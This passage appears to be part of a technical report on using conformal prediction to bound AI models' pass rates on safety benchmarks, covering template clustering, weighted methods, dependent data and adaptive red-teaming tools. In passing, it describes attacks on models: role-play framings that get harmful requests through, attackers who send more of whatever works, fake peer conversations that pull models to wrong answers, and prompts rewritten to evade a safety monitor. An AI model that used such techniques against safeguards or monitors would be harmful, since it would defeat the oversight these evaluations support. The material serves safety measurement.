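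In a simulation by Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban with 200 past items and batches of 100, ordinary 90% prediction sets covered 90.2% of future results on average, but they covered at least 90% of the batch in only 61% of 500 trials. The batch method, set to reach 90% coverage with 95% confidence, reached that coverage in 96.6% of trials, with somewhat wider sets.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) explains the variation in coverage with an urn. Suppose the threshold is the highest of 50 past scores. The urn starts with 50 balls marked "covered" and one marked "missed". For each future item, someone draws a ball, notes its mark and returns it with another of the same kind. The first future item is missed with probability 1/51, or 2.0%. If it is, the second is missed with probability 2/52, or 3.8%, because one miss suggests that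 the threshold is too low for the others too.

Misses therefore cluster. On average, about one of the next 50 scores exceeds the threshold, but five or more do so 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.3% if misses were independent. The 2.8% is also the probability used to rule out a total of five bad templates. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the exact distribution for any batch size and threshold position. For an unlimited batch and this threshold, the distribution's 95% bound on the share of misses is 5.8%, the same as the confidence bound.

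These formulas assume that no scores tie, so with pass/fail results an analyst has to add a tiny random number to each score to break the ties. After 50 passes, every future failure will score above the threshold, and a few future passes may too. An upper bound on the number of future scores above the threshold is therefore also an upper bound on the number of failures.

Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain also derived a bound that holds for all levels α at once. With it, an analyst can choose the level after seeing the data, which isn't valid under the ordinary guarantee, and so can correct a claim like Mouzouni's reliability level. GPT-4.1's level was 94.6% on 500 maths questions. The uniform bound is 9.6 points lower, so at least 85% of the next 500 answers should be right, with 95% confidence. The hypergeometric bound from the same counts is higher, at 92.2%, because it doesn't have to cover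 every level and every distribution of scores. Fermanian, Humbert and Blanchard (2025), in *Transductive Conformal Inference for Full Ranking*, also found a formula of this kind too conservative in practice and computed a tighter limit numerically.

### Templates as the units

All these methods require past and future units to be exchangeable, and wordings from shared templates are not. An analyst who ignores this and applies the hypergeometric bound to individual items gets a much more optimistic result. In the concentrated arrangement, 40 of 1,000 items failed, and the bound allows 56 failures among the next 1,000, for a pass rate of at least 94.4%. Bad templates produce failures in blocks of 20, so a second release with three bad templates has 60 failures and exceeds the limit. If 4% of all possible templates are bad, the item-level bound fails for about 39% of pairs of releases instead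 of the nominal 5%. With templates as the units, the bound fails less than 1% of the time.

Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban leave open how to predict results for a batch of new groups. Hierarchical exchangeability, which allows swaps of whole templates, is enough for this if the analyst reduces each template to one number, such as its failure rate. In the spread arrangement, no template failed on more than one of its 20 wordings. With at least 95% confidence, at most four of the next 50 templates will fail on more than one wording. In the worst case, those four fail on all 20 wordings and the other 46 fail on one each. That makes 126 failures in 1,000 items, so the second release's pass rate is at least 87.4%. This bound is valid but cautious, since no template in the first release came close to failing on every wording.

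The makers also have to produce the second release in the same way as the first. The two sets of templates are no longer exchangeable if the makers write harder scenarios because models have started to pass the old ones, or if the developer has since trained the model on the first release. The bound can then be far too optimistic.

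## Weighted conformal methods when test items differ from the benchmark

The methods so far assume that new items come from the same source as the benchmark's items. A developer who wants the pass rate in real use can't assume this, because users send a different mix of requests. Two conformal methods handle such differences by weighting the calibration items. Likelihood-ratio weights correct for a difference that the analyst knows, while fixed weights limit the effect of an unknown difference that the analyst believes is small.

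### Likelihood-ratio weights

Suppose 40 of the benchmark's 50 templates make a harmful request directly, and the other ten make it through role-play. Suppose also that both bad templates in the concentrated arrangement involve role-play. The model then passes all 800 direct items but only 160 of the 200 role-play items. In real use, half of the requests involve role-play, compared with a fifth of the benchmark items.

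An item's likelihood ratio is the share of its kind in real use divided by the share of its kind in the benchmark. This is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a direct item and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a role-play item. The weighted pass rate is the total weight of the passes divided by the total weight of all items:

(800 × 0.625 + 160 × 2.5) / (800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5) = 900/1,000 = 90%.

The same model that passes 96% of the benchmark would therefore pass about 90% of real requests.

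Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced these weights to conformal prediction in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Covariate shift means that the mix of prompts changes but the model's behaviour on any given prompt does not. Their method gives each calibration score its prompt's weight, w(xᵢ), and adds a score of infinity with the new prompt's weight, w(x). The analyst divides all the weights by their sum, then finds the threshold by adding them up from the lowest score, as in the hierarchical method.

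If we saw the 1,000 calibration items and the new item from real use together, without knowing which was new, a role-play item would be four times as likely as a direct item to be the new one, because its likelihood ratio is four times as large. The weights are these probabilities, so the new item scores at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

Ordinary split conformal prediction gave the set {pass} at the 95% level, but that set would cover only about 90% of real requests. In the weighted version, passes account for 89.8% of the total weight when the new request involves role-play and 89.9% when it is direct. Both shares are below 90%, so the weighted set is {pass, fail} at both the 90% and 95% levels.

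### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the results depend more heavily on some items, which reduces precision. Tibshirani and colleagues measure the loss with a common rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640. It would fall to 78 if role-play made up half of real use but only one of the 50 templates.

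This calculation does not account for clustering. Applying the same formula to templates instead of items gives 32 effective templates out of 50 in the original example, and about four if only one template involves role-play.

Even an effective sample size of 32 is too optimistic here, because the formula uses only the weights and ignores where the failures are. With 32, the standard error of the 90% rate would be √(0.9 × 0.1/32), or 5.3 percentage points. Summing the weighted differences from 90% within each template, as in Miller's clustered formula, gives 6.6 points. The unweighted figure was 2.8 points. Both bad templates are in the group with the larger weights, so the number of bad templates affects the weighted rate more than the unweighted one.

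Tibshirani and colleagues prove the conformal guarantee for independent items, so clustering affects it too. An analyst can meet this condition by picking one wording at random from each template, if the templates are independent. For a new role-play scenario, the weight placed at infinity is then 2.5/52.5, or 4.8% of the total, so a 95% prediction set can be {pass} only if the model passes all 50 picked items.

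### When the weights are wrong

Suppose the analyst believes that 30% of real requests involve role-play, but the true share is 50%. The weights become 0.875 and 1.5, and the weighted pass rate is 94% instead of 90%. The 4-point error is the 20-point error in the share multiplied by the 20-point difference between the two pass rates. If the model did equally well on both kinds of request, wrong shares would not affect the estimate.

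With the wrong weights, the conformal set's guarantee holds for an imaginary population in which 30% of requests involve role-play. If the two kinds of prompt are otherwise the same, that population differs from real use by 20 points in total variation distance. Coverage of real requests can therefore be at most 20 points below the target, as long as the analyst chose the weights without looking at the results. In this case the shortfall is 3 points, because the 93% set is {pass}, which covers 90% of real requests. *Weighted Conformal Clustering* (Nath, Hur and Allen, 2026) also bounds the coverage lost through estimated weights, for a method that predicts which group a data point belongs to.

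Weighting cannot correct for kinds of requests that the benchmark leaves out. If 10% of real requests were long conversations and the benchmark had none, the likelihood ratio for those requests would be infinite. If the model passed 90% of the other requests, its overall pass rate could be anywhere from 81% to 91%.

The two-category example also assumes that the benchmark's role-play prompts are like users' role-play prompts. Tibshirani and colleagues illustrate this kind of assumption with two hospitals. Suppose patients with a sensitive trait have the same mix of other characteristics at both hospitals, and so do patients without it. The likelihood ratio then depends only on how common the trait is at each hospital, so one hospital can report the share of its patients with the trait without revealing who they are. A developer could similarly give an outside evaluator the share of each kind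 of request without handing over users' messages, but the evaluator would have to trust that users' prompts of each kind are comparable to the benchmark's.

Without such categories, an analyst can estimate the weights by training a classifier to tell benchmark prompts from real ones. If the classifier gives a prompt probability c of being real, the prompt's weight is c/(1 − c). The analyst needs a sample of real prompts but doesn't need to grade the model's responses to them.

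Tibshirani and colleagues tested known and estimated weights on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. For each of 5,000 random splits of the data, they created a shifted test set by resampling the measurements with known weights. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted test points but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Using the known weights raised coverage on the shifted points to 90.8%, and weights estimated by either of two kinds of classifier raised it to 91.0%. Coverage varied more from split to split with weights than without, and the smaller effective sample size fully explained the difference.

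Those data had only five features, and one of the classifiers, logistic regression, assumed exactly the form of shift the researchers had created. Estimating weights for text is much harder. Kaur found that benchmark prompts have little textual similarity to real queries, so a classifier could probably separate the two almost perfectly. Suppose it gave ten of the 1,000 benchmark prompts a 99% probability of being real and the others a 1% probability. The ten would have 99% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about ten.

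The mix of real requests must also not depend on the calibration results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift requires a test distribution fixed in advance. Attackers can break this condition by learning which prompts work and sending more of them. If role-play users all switched to the two bad templates, the share of role-play would still be 50%, but the model would pass only half of all requests.

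### Fixed weights for an unknown difference

Often an analyst suspects that some calibration items are less relevant than others but can't say how the distribution has changed. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this situation in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The analyst chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration item in advance, giving higher weights to items that seem more like the new one. A score of infinity always gets a weight of 1. The analyst then finds the threshold as with likelihood-ratio weights.

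To measure how far the data are from exchangeable, the theorem considers what would happen if the new item traded places with a calibration item. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new item's score last, and let Rⁱ be the list after item i and the new item have traded places. Barber and colleagues proved that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ vᵢ × d(R, Rⁱ), with vᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. The theorem makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the items. If they are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds, whatever weights the analyst chose. Likelihood-ratio weights don't have this property. If there is no shift and the analyst uses weights that correct for one, coverage can fall below the target.

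The proof depends on swapping the new item with the item at a random position, chosen from the n + 1 positions with probabilities equal to the normalized weights. (Choosing the last position leaves the list unchanged.) A position is "strange" if its score is above the weighted 1 − α quantile of the full list. By the definition of a quantile, strange positions hold at most α of the total weight. If the prediction set misses the new item, then the new item's position after the swap must be strange.

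If the distribution did not change, a position picked this way would be strange with probability at most α. Swapping the new item with item i can raise that probability by at most d(R, Rⁱ). Averaging these increases over the random choice of position gives the sum in the theorem. The argument works only if the weight at infinity is at least as large as any other, so no item can have a weight above 1.

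With all weights equal to 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, so the theorem also limits how much coverage that method can lose. In the role-play example, suppose the items are independent, the true pass rate is 96% on benchmark items and 90% in real use, and the analyst ignores the difference. Swapping a benchmark result with a real one changes the distribution of the results by 6 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees that a nominal 95% set covers at least 89% of real requests. The set {pass} covers 90%, one point more than the guarantee.

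### Choosing the weights

For data that change gradually, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age, such as 0.99 for the latest item and 0.99² for the one before it. Suppose the items are independent, and the distance between a past item's distribution and the new item's grows by at most 0.01 percentage points per step. Coverage could then be up to 10 points below the target with 1,000 equally weighted items. The shrinking weights reduce the maximum loss to 2 points, but they also reduce the effective sample size to about 199.

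The same weights help after a sudden change, such as a model update, if enough items have arrived since. The loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of items since the change. This bound is still 37 percentage points after 100 items but falls to 4.9 after 300.

Lower weights on doubtful items reduce the possible loss of coverage but make the prediction sets larger. If every item has a weight of zero, no coverage is lost, but the set contains every outcome. Barber and colleagues leave open how to choose the best weights, but they say that a rough idea of how the data change, such as knowing that recent items are more relevant, is usually enough.

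Weights can also depend on similarity. In an experiment on the 2020 US presidential election, researchers calibrated on 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 other counties. They gave more weight to counties whose populations were similar to the target county's in 2016. Because the weights used 2016 data, they were fixed independently of the 2020 results. Weighting raised coverage from 74.3% to 82.0% against a target of 90%, which removed only about half of the shortfall.

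The theorem's distances are rarely known, so it is hard to get a number from the theorem that an analyst can report. Each distance depends on how the whole list would be distributed over repeated benchmarks, but an analyst has only one benchmark and hasn't seen the new item's score, which is part of the list. In the role-play example, finding the 6-point distance required knowing the pass rate in real use, which is what the developer wanted to find out. An analyst with a graded sample of real requests could estimate the distance, but could instead calibrate on that sample directly.

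### The fixed-weight theorem and clustered templates

The theorem allows any kind of dependence, but it may not solve the problem of clustered items. The concentrated benchmark provides a simple test. Suppose all items from a template pass or fail together, templates are independent, and each template passes with probability p = 0.96. The new item comes from a fifty-first template.

Before any swap, all 20 wordings of each template have the same result. Exchanging one wording with the new item changes nothing if the two templates have the same result. If they have different results, the exchange leaves one wording that disagrees with the other 19, which could never happen in the original data. The distance is therefore the probability that two templates have different results:

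2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.96 × 0.04 = 7.7%.

This distance is the same for all 1,000 items, so ordinary split conformal prediction at a nominal 90% guarantees only 82.3% coverage of new items. Hierarchical exchangeability gives a tighter guarantee of 88.3% for clusters of equal size. Actual average coverage is about 96%, because the set {pass} alone covers 96% of new items. The 82.3% guarantee depends on the unknown pass rate. For a model that passes 80% of templates, the distance would be 32 points.

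Weights don't help, because every calibration item is equally far from the new one. Suppose the analyst gives one wording of each template a weight of 1 and the other 19 a weight of zero. The theorem then guarantees 82.5% coverage, because the distances still depend on the zero-weight items. Deleting those items gives the same prediction set but raises the guarantee to the full 90%, because the remaining 50 items and the new one are exchangeable.

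The guarantee is weaker if the scores carry more information. If each template had its own harm score, shared by all its wordings but by no other template, any exchange would be obvious and the distance would be 1. Including the prompt text has nearly the same effect, because a wording from the fifty-first template would stand out among 19 wordings of another scenario. The theorem would then subtract almost 100 points from the nominal coverage, so it would guarantee nothing.

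The theorem is better suited to drift, in which recent items differ little from the next one and the analyst can give older items less weight. It can give a useful guarantee even when the data as a whole are far from exchangeable. For example, Barber and colleagues consider independent results whose success rate alternates between slightly above and slightly below 50%. If the rates are 51% and 49%, coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points, even though a long sequence would be easy to tell apart from any exchangeable one. New templates aren't drift, because they are no more like one old template than another.

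### Bounding an expected loss

Coverage counts every miss equally, but some safety failures are worse than others. Conformal risk control instead limits the average of a loss, which can be any bounded measure of harm. It does this by adjusting a setting, such as how strictly a filter blocks suspicious responses. The loss on any item must never increase as the filter gets stricter.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, combined this method with fixed weights. If W is the sum of the calibration items' weights and B is the largest possible loss, the analyst picks the least strict setting at which

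(weighted total loss + B)/(W + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next item is then at most α plus the range of the loss times the weighted sum of total variation distances. If the items are exchangeable, the distances are zero and the expected loss is at most α.

Suppose the loss is 1 when a harmful response gets past the filter and 0 otherwise, and the developer wants an expected loss of at most 2%. With the 1,000 benchmark items equally weighted, (harmful responses let through + 1)/1,001 must be at most 0.02, so the developer makes the filter stricter until it lets through no more than 19 of the 40 harmful responses. If the benchmark items and the next item were exchangeable, the probability that the response to the next item is harmful and gets past the filter would be at most 2%.

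The 2% is an average over repeated benchmarks, so it isn't a confidence bound on the filtered system's failure rate. The failure rate with the filter chosen on one particular benchmark could be higher. The developer could get a confidence bound by holding the filter fixed and testing the whole system on fresh items, using a method suited to the dependence among them.

The method is even less useful for a model with no adjustable setting. With 40 failures, the left side of the condition is always 41/1,001, or 4.1%, and if that isn't below the chosen α, there is nothing to adjust. Reporting 4.1% as an upper bound would repeat the mistake in Mouzouni's reliability level, which is one minus this number.

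Farinhas and colleagues measure the distances on the complete items, including their prompts, so exchanging items from different templates can again be obvious from the text. They suggest weights that shrink exponentially as the distance grows. This requires at least a rough guess at the true distances, which they describe as "typically unknown". For a steady drift, their rule gives the same shrinking weights that Barber and colleagues suggested.

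They also try weights based on the similarity between the new question and each calibration question. Because these weights depend on the data, the analyst has to modify the fixed-weight bound by replacing each distance with an average of the distances conditional on the weights.

### How much coverage language models lose

Changing the subject of the questions can reduce coverage far more than the examples above suggest. *SConU* (2025) calibrated prediction sets on the psychology questions in the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro and tested them on its 13 other subjects. The target error rate, meaning the share of sets that miss the right answer, was 28%. The actual rate was usually higher and reached 83% on maths questions.

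*SConU* filters out test questions on which the model's uncertainty is unusual compared with the calibration questions. After filtering, error rates were generally close to or below the target, but the guarantee covers only the remaining questions. Filtering a safety benchmark this way might remove the unfamiliar prompts on which the model is most likely to fail, so the result couldn't substitute for the pass rate on all prompts.

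Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, tried instead to improve the score by combining how often a model gives an answer with how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about that answer at each internal layer. They compared it with a version of the *SConU* method on five models, calibrating on one MMLU-Pro subject and testing on another. The average error rate fell from 14.4% to 11.9%, and the average set shrank from 2.17 answers to 1.80. The summary of these results doesn't give a target error rate, so it doesn't show whether coverage reached its nominal level. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their scores restore the guarantee when the subject changes.

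Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They calibrated 90% prediction sets on answers that each model gave alone. Coverage fell to 73.9% when the models saw the same kinds of questions with an invented conversation in which other language models all gave the same wrong answer.

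When the invented peers all gave the right answer, or disagreed with one another, coverage rose to about 94%. When they all gave the wrong answer, and each model had its own threshold, Gemma-2-9B kept its 90% coverage while Qwen2.5-7B fell to 61%. In a broader test with six models and seven types of task, average coverage was 69.8%.

Likelihood-ratio weights can't repair this loss. The mix of questions hasn't changed, so every question has a weight of 1. The model's behaviour on a given question has changed, and covariate shift assumes that it stays the same. If an analyst counted the conversation as part of the prompt, the change would be a covariate shift. But an attacker who writes the conversation can change it at any time, so there is no fixed distribution from which to compute a ratio.

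The fixed-weight theorem still applies, but its guarantee is weak here. Coverage fell by 16 points, so the weighted sum of distances must be at least that large. No choice of weights would favour calibration items closer to the new conditions, because the models answered every calibration item alone.

Average coverage can also hide much larger losses on some questions. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities, and considered an attacker who targets only the 10% of questions on which the system is least confident. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answers. Coverage fell from 92.2% to 51.9% on the targeted questions but only from 90.1% to 86.0% overall, so a developer who monitored the overall figure might not notice the attack.

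Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure brought average coverage back to 90.0%. The average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four possible answers, which made the sets much less informative. This remedy also requires the developer to anticipate the pressure, which is difficult if an attacker controls it.

The table compares coverage before and after weighting in these experiments and in three others by Barber and colleagues. One of the three uses data on electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. The other two use simulated data with gradual or sudden changes.

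| Difference between calibration and test data | Target | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled wing-noise data, Tibshirani and colleagues | 90% | 82.2% | 90.8% (true weights) |
| Simulated gradual drift, Barber and colleagues | 90% | 83.8% | 88.8% |
| Simulated sudden changes, Barber and colleagues | 90% | 83.5% | 88.4% |
| Electricity transfers over time, Barber and colleagues | 90% | 85.2% | 89.0% |
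| Eastern counties to other counties, Barber and colleagues | 90% | 74.3% | 82.0% |
| Psychology to maths questions, *SConU* | 72% | 17% | not reported |
| Answers alone to unanimous wrong peers, Hu and Su | 90% | 73.9% | no change |

Weighting worked best when the researchers knew how the data had shifted or had recent data that resembled the new items. Often neither condition holds for a safety benchmark. Its prompts may differ from real requests in unknown ways, and the deployed model may have access to documents, tools or messages from other agents that the test did not include. The experiments with language models also used questions with known right answers rather than harmful requests, so the loss on a refusal benchmark could be much larger or smaller.

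A developer who can count the kinds of requests in real use can still report a weighted pass rate, along with the assumed shares and the effective number of templates. Grading even a small random sample of real requests would check those assumptions. In the role-play example, a sample of 200 independent requests would give a 95% margin of about 4 points around a 90% pass rate, compared with 13 points for the weighted benchmark.

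## Items that arrive in sequence or depend on earlier results

A deployed model produces results one after another, and some automated testers choose each prompt based on the model's earlier responses. In both cases order matters, so the items are not exchangeable. Conformal methods can still work if dependence fades over time, if they include a correction after each result, or if the tester's selection probabilities are known.

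### Dependence that fades with distance

Suppose a developer grades a deployed model's responses in the order they occur. Neighbouring requests often come from the same user, so their results tend to agree, while results from requests a week apart depend little on each other. A sequence is called mixing if the dependence between its past and its future fades as the gap between them grows.

The mixing coefficient β(τ) measures the dependence between all results up to some point and those that remain after skipping the next τ results. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of these two stretches and the one they would have if they were independent. A sequence is β-mixing if β(τ) goes to zero as τ grows. It is stationary if a stretch of a given length has the same joint distribution wherever it starts, which rules out model updates and changes in what users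 ask.

Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, proved that ordinary split conformal prediction nearly keeps its guarantee on stationary β-mixing data. Average coverage is at least 1 − α minus an extra error with three parts:

- the margin within which the share of calibration scores below a threshold should match the true probability
- the chance that the share falls outside this margin
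- the dependence between the new item and the data used to fit the score function.

The proof divides the calibration data into blocks and treats distant blocks as almost independent, but the analyst doesn't have to choose any blocks. The bound is loose. Even for 1,000 independent items, its basic version allows a coverage loss of about 6 percentage points, while the ordinary guarantee allows none.

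In simulations, the actual losses in coverage were much smaller. Oliveira and colleagues set a 90% coverage target and generated data from a process that switches between two hidden states. Coverage fell below 88% only when the process stayed in its current state more than 99.9% of the time. In a second simulation, each value was a fixed multiple of the previous one plus noise. Coverage stayed above 89% for multiples up to 0.99, then dropped to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999.

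Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explained these small losses with a sharper bound. For a score function fitted on separate, independent data, the loss of coverage is at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ),

for whichever gap τ makes this smallest. The fixed-weight theorem for drift is weak here because swapping two single items would break up runs of similar neighbours. Barber and Pananjady instead cut the sequence into two long stretches, reverse their order and delete τ items between them. If dependence fades within τ steps, the rearranged sequence looks almost like the original, so the new item is nearly as likely to hold one rank as another. Deleting τ scores shifts the ranks by at most τ places, which gives the first term. They also constructed sequences whose loss is at least (1 − α)/4 times the bound, so no much better bound is possible under the same assumptions.

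For example, suppose each request in a stream has a 95% chance of reusing the previous request's template and otherwise uses a new one. As before, 4% of templates are bad and fail every time. Runs of one template then average 20 items, and β(τ) is 0.0768 × 0.95^(τ + 1). With 1,000 calibration items, the best gap is 39 and the loss is at most 3.9 + 2.0 = 5.9 points. With 10,000 items, the loss is at most about 1 point.

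### Why a benchmark's templates usually don't mix

Shuffling can scatter a template's wordings across the benchmark, so one bad template might supply items 3, 410 and 988. The first 400 results then show roughly how many bad templates the benchmark contains, and so how many failures to expect in the last 400. Skipping the 200 items in between doesn't remove this dependence. Barber and Pananjady point out that exchangeable data can have large mixing coefficients when the items are not independent. Exchangeability still justifies predictions for items from the same shuffled list, but neither exchangeability nor mixing justifies predictions for an item from a template outside the benchmark's 50.

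The mixing results apply to template clusters only if each template's wordings are adjacent and each block is short relative to the sequence. If 1,000 items formed two blocks of 500, the gap would have to remove about half the data, and the bound would allow a loss of about 50 points. Blocks of exactly 20 also break stationarity, because item 21 always starts a new template, whereas the runs in the stream example end at random.

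Oliveira and colleagues have a more general theorem that doesn't need full stationarity or any particular order. It applies to 50 independent templates of equal size, but with a standard concentration inequality it allows a loss of about 23 points. The hierarchical analysis limits the loss to less than 2 points for the same data, so it is the better choice for templates.

### Adaptive conformal inference

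A model update can change the pass rate overnight, and then even a mixing guarantee fails. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method that assumes nothing about how the data change. It starts from an error level α₁ and adjusts the level after each result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + g(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the prediction set at step t missed the result and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which tends to make the next set larger. Each hit raises it by 0.001, so nine hits offset one miss.

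The first of the proof's two steps shows that the level stays between −g and 1 + g. When the level is below 0, the method returns every outcome and cannot miss, so the level rises. When it is above 1, the method returns an empty set and always misses, so the level falls. No update changes the level by more than g, so it can go at most g outside the range from 0 to 1.

Second, adding up the updates over T steps cancels all the intermediate levels and leaves

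α_(T+1) − α₁ = g × (Tα − number of misses).

Dividing by gT shows that the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + g)/(gT).

For 1,000 steps with g = 0.01 and a start at 0.1, this is 0.91/10, or 9.1 percentage points. The share of misses could therefore be as low as 0.9%. It can be at most 11.1%, not 19.1%, because a surplus of misses requires the level to fall, and it can fall only from 0.1 to −0.01. After 10,000 steps, the 9.1 points shrink to 0.9.

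A larger g tightens the limit and speeds up the response to a change, but makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès set g to 0.005 in their experiments. In one, they forecast vote totals in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate election night in 2020. Coverage stayed close to 90% throughout with the adaptive method, but with a fixed level it dropped well below 90% when the results moved to a new time zone.

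The guarantee holds for every possible sequence, even one chosen by an attacker who sees the prediction sets, but it ensures coverage only on average over the stream. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore calls it "a weaker guarantee" than the usual one. For example, a method with 100% coverage on weekdays and 65% at weekends would satisfy a 90% target.

For pass/fail results, we can learn almost nothing about the pass rate from the running share of misses. Suppose a developer calibrates on the 1,000 benchmark items, scored 0 or 1 as before, and sets α to 0.1. The method returns {pass, fail} when its level is below 4%, {pass} when it is between 4% and 100%, and an empty set when it is above 100%. The table shows the long-run outcome if the deployed model's results are independent.

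| True pass rate | {pass} | {pass, fail} | Empty set | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 94% of steps | 0% | 6% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 0% | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The method's prediction sets miss the true result equally often for a model that fails every time and one that passes 96% of the time. For the good model, the method must return some empty sets to bring the share of misses up to 10%. A rise in the number of {pass, fail} sets would be a sign that something had changed. But the method needs the true result after every step, and a developer who has all the true results can count the failures directly.

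### Monitoring with few labels

Grading every response is often too expensive. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, developed a method that either returns a prediction set or asks for the true label at each step. It asks at random and uses the answers to estimate how well each possible threshold would have done. A prediction set containing every possible label would trivially achieve coverage, so the method also rewards tighter thresholds.

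Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts into 14 categories, one for safe prompts and 13 for different risks. The monitor's accuracy was 79% on ordinary prompts but 59% on 6,404 prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. On the rewritten prompts, the method requested labels about 5% of the time. With its coverage setting at 75% and 64 possible thresholds, it covered the true category in 72% of steps, counting each label request as a miss. The theorem guarantees only about 48% in this case. The prediction sets contained three categories on average. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the difference "surprisingly small".

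The guarantee assumes that the stream is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their prompts in response to the monitor. The outcomes are also prompt categories rather than the model's passes and failures. To estimate a pass rate, a developer could grade a random sample of the responses. Dependence between responses wouldn't invalidate the margin of error, because the margin would apply only to that stream and the randomness would come from the choice of which responses to grade.

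### Forecasting the scores of AI agents

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) applied both split conformal prediction and the adaptive method to 50 AI agents in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation*, a workshop poster at the machine learning conference ICML. They collected data every hour and forecast each agent's overall score up to 72 hours ahead. The score combines benchmarks (35%), adoption (25%, including downloads and GitHub stars), public sentiment (20%) and the health of the surrounding software project (20%), none of which is a safety pass rate.

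At 24 hours, the split conformal intervals' coverage was within 2 percentage points of every nominal level tested. The 80% intervals covered 81% of scores and had an average width of 0.098. For comparison, the coding agent Claude Code scored 0.606. After a new release of another coding agent, Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage after the release. In quiet periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the split conformal ones.

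Consecutive 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart overlap by 23 hours, so their errors are probably far from exchangeable. The exchangeability guarantee that Gao and colleagues cite therefore doesn't strictly apply, although mixing could explain why coverage was still close to the target.

The results for individual agents are less clear. Gao and colleagues report average coverage of 80.4% across all 50 agents, but their figures for the 35 stable agents (80%) and the 15 volatile ones (64.6%) would average about 75%. Calibrating the volatile agents separately raised their coverage to 80.4% and widened their intervals by 22%.

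A developer could forecast an hourly safety pass rate in the same way, but the interval would be for the next measured rate, not the underlying one.

### Prompts chosen from earlier results

Automated red-teaming tools often search for a weakness and then send more prompts of the kind that exposed it. Suppose that after the 1,000 benchmark items, such a tool finds that the model fails most often on role-play prompts, and makes 90% of its new prompts role-play. In the earlier example, the model passed every direct prompt and 80% of role-play prompts. If the new prompts are otherwise like the old ones, the ordinary 95% prediction set, {pass}, covers only 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82% of them.

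*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* gives weights that restore the guarantee. As with likelihood-ratio weights, an item's weight is the probability that it was the new one, given all n + 1 items but not their order. In general, this is

(total probability of all orderings with that item last) / (total probability of all orderings).

If the items are exchangeable, every weight is 1/(n + 1), and the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

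Suppose a tool tests a model with two prompts, each either direct or role-play. The tool chooses the first kind with equal probability. It does the same for the second if the model passes the first, but after a failure it repeats the same kind of prompt 90% of the time. In this example, both prompts are role-play and the model failed the first. To decide whether "pass" belongs in the second item's prediction set, the analyst compares the two possible orders of a failure and a pass. The tool would choose these prompts with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if the failure came first and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the pass came first. The second item's weight is therefore 0.45/0.70, or 64%, instead of 50%. The model's own probabilities of passing and failing are the same in both orders, so they cancel out.

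As with covariate shift, this requires the model to behave the same way on a given prompt at every step, so earlier messages in the conversation count as part of the prompt. The analyst also needs the probability that the tool would have chosen each prompt after every possible history, including histories that never happened.

Even with these probabilities, the weights are hard to compute exactly because there are so many orderings. For 1,001 items, the number of orderings has more than 2,500 digits. If the first 1,000 items are independent draws from one distribution and the tool chose only the last three, the calculation still has about a billion terms. The researchers therefore approximate the weights using only the most recent steps.

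They tested the approximation on protein design and on active learning, in which a model chooses which data points to have labelled. Their method kept its target coverage in the reported tests, while unweighted conformal prediction lost coverage, as did adaptive conformal inference, which they included only in the active learning tests. The weighted intervals were sometimes infinitely wide in the protein tests, but limiting how strongly the model could favour particular choices kept them finite. In the extreme case, a red-teaming tool always picks the single most promising prompt. If the observed order is the only possible one, the new item has all the weight and the prediction set contains every outcome.

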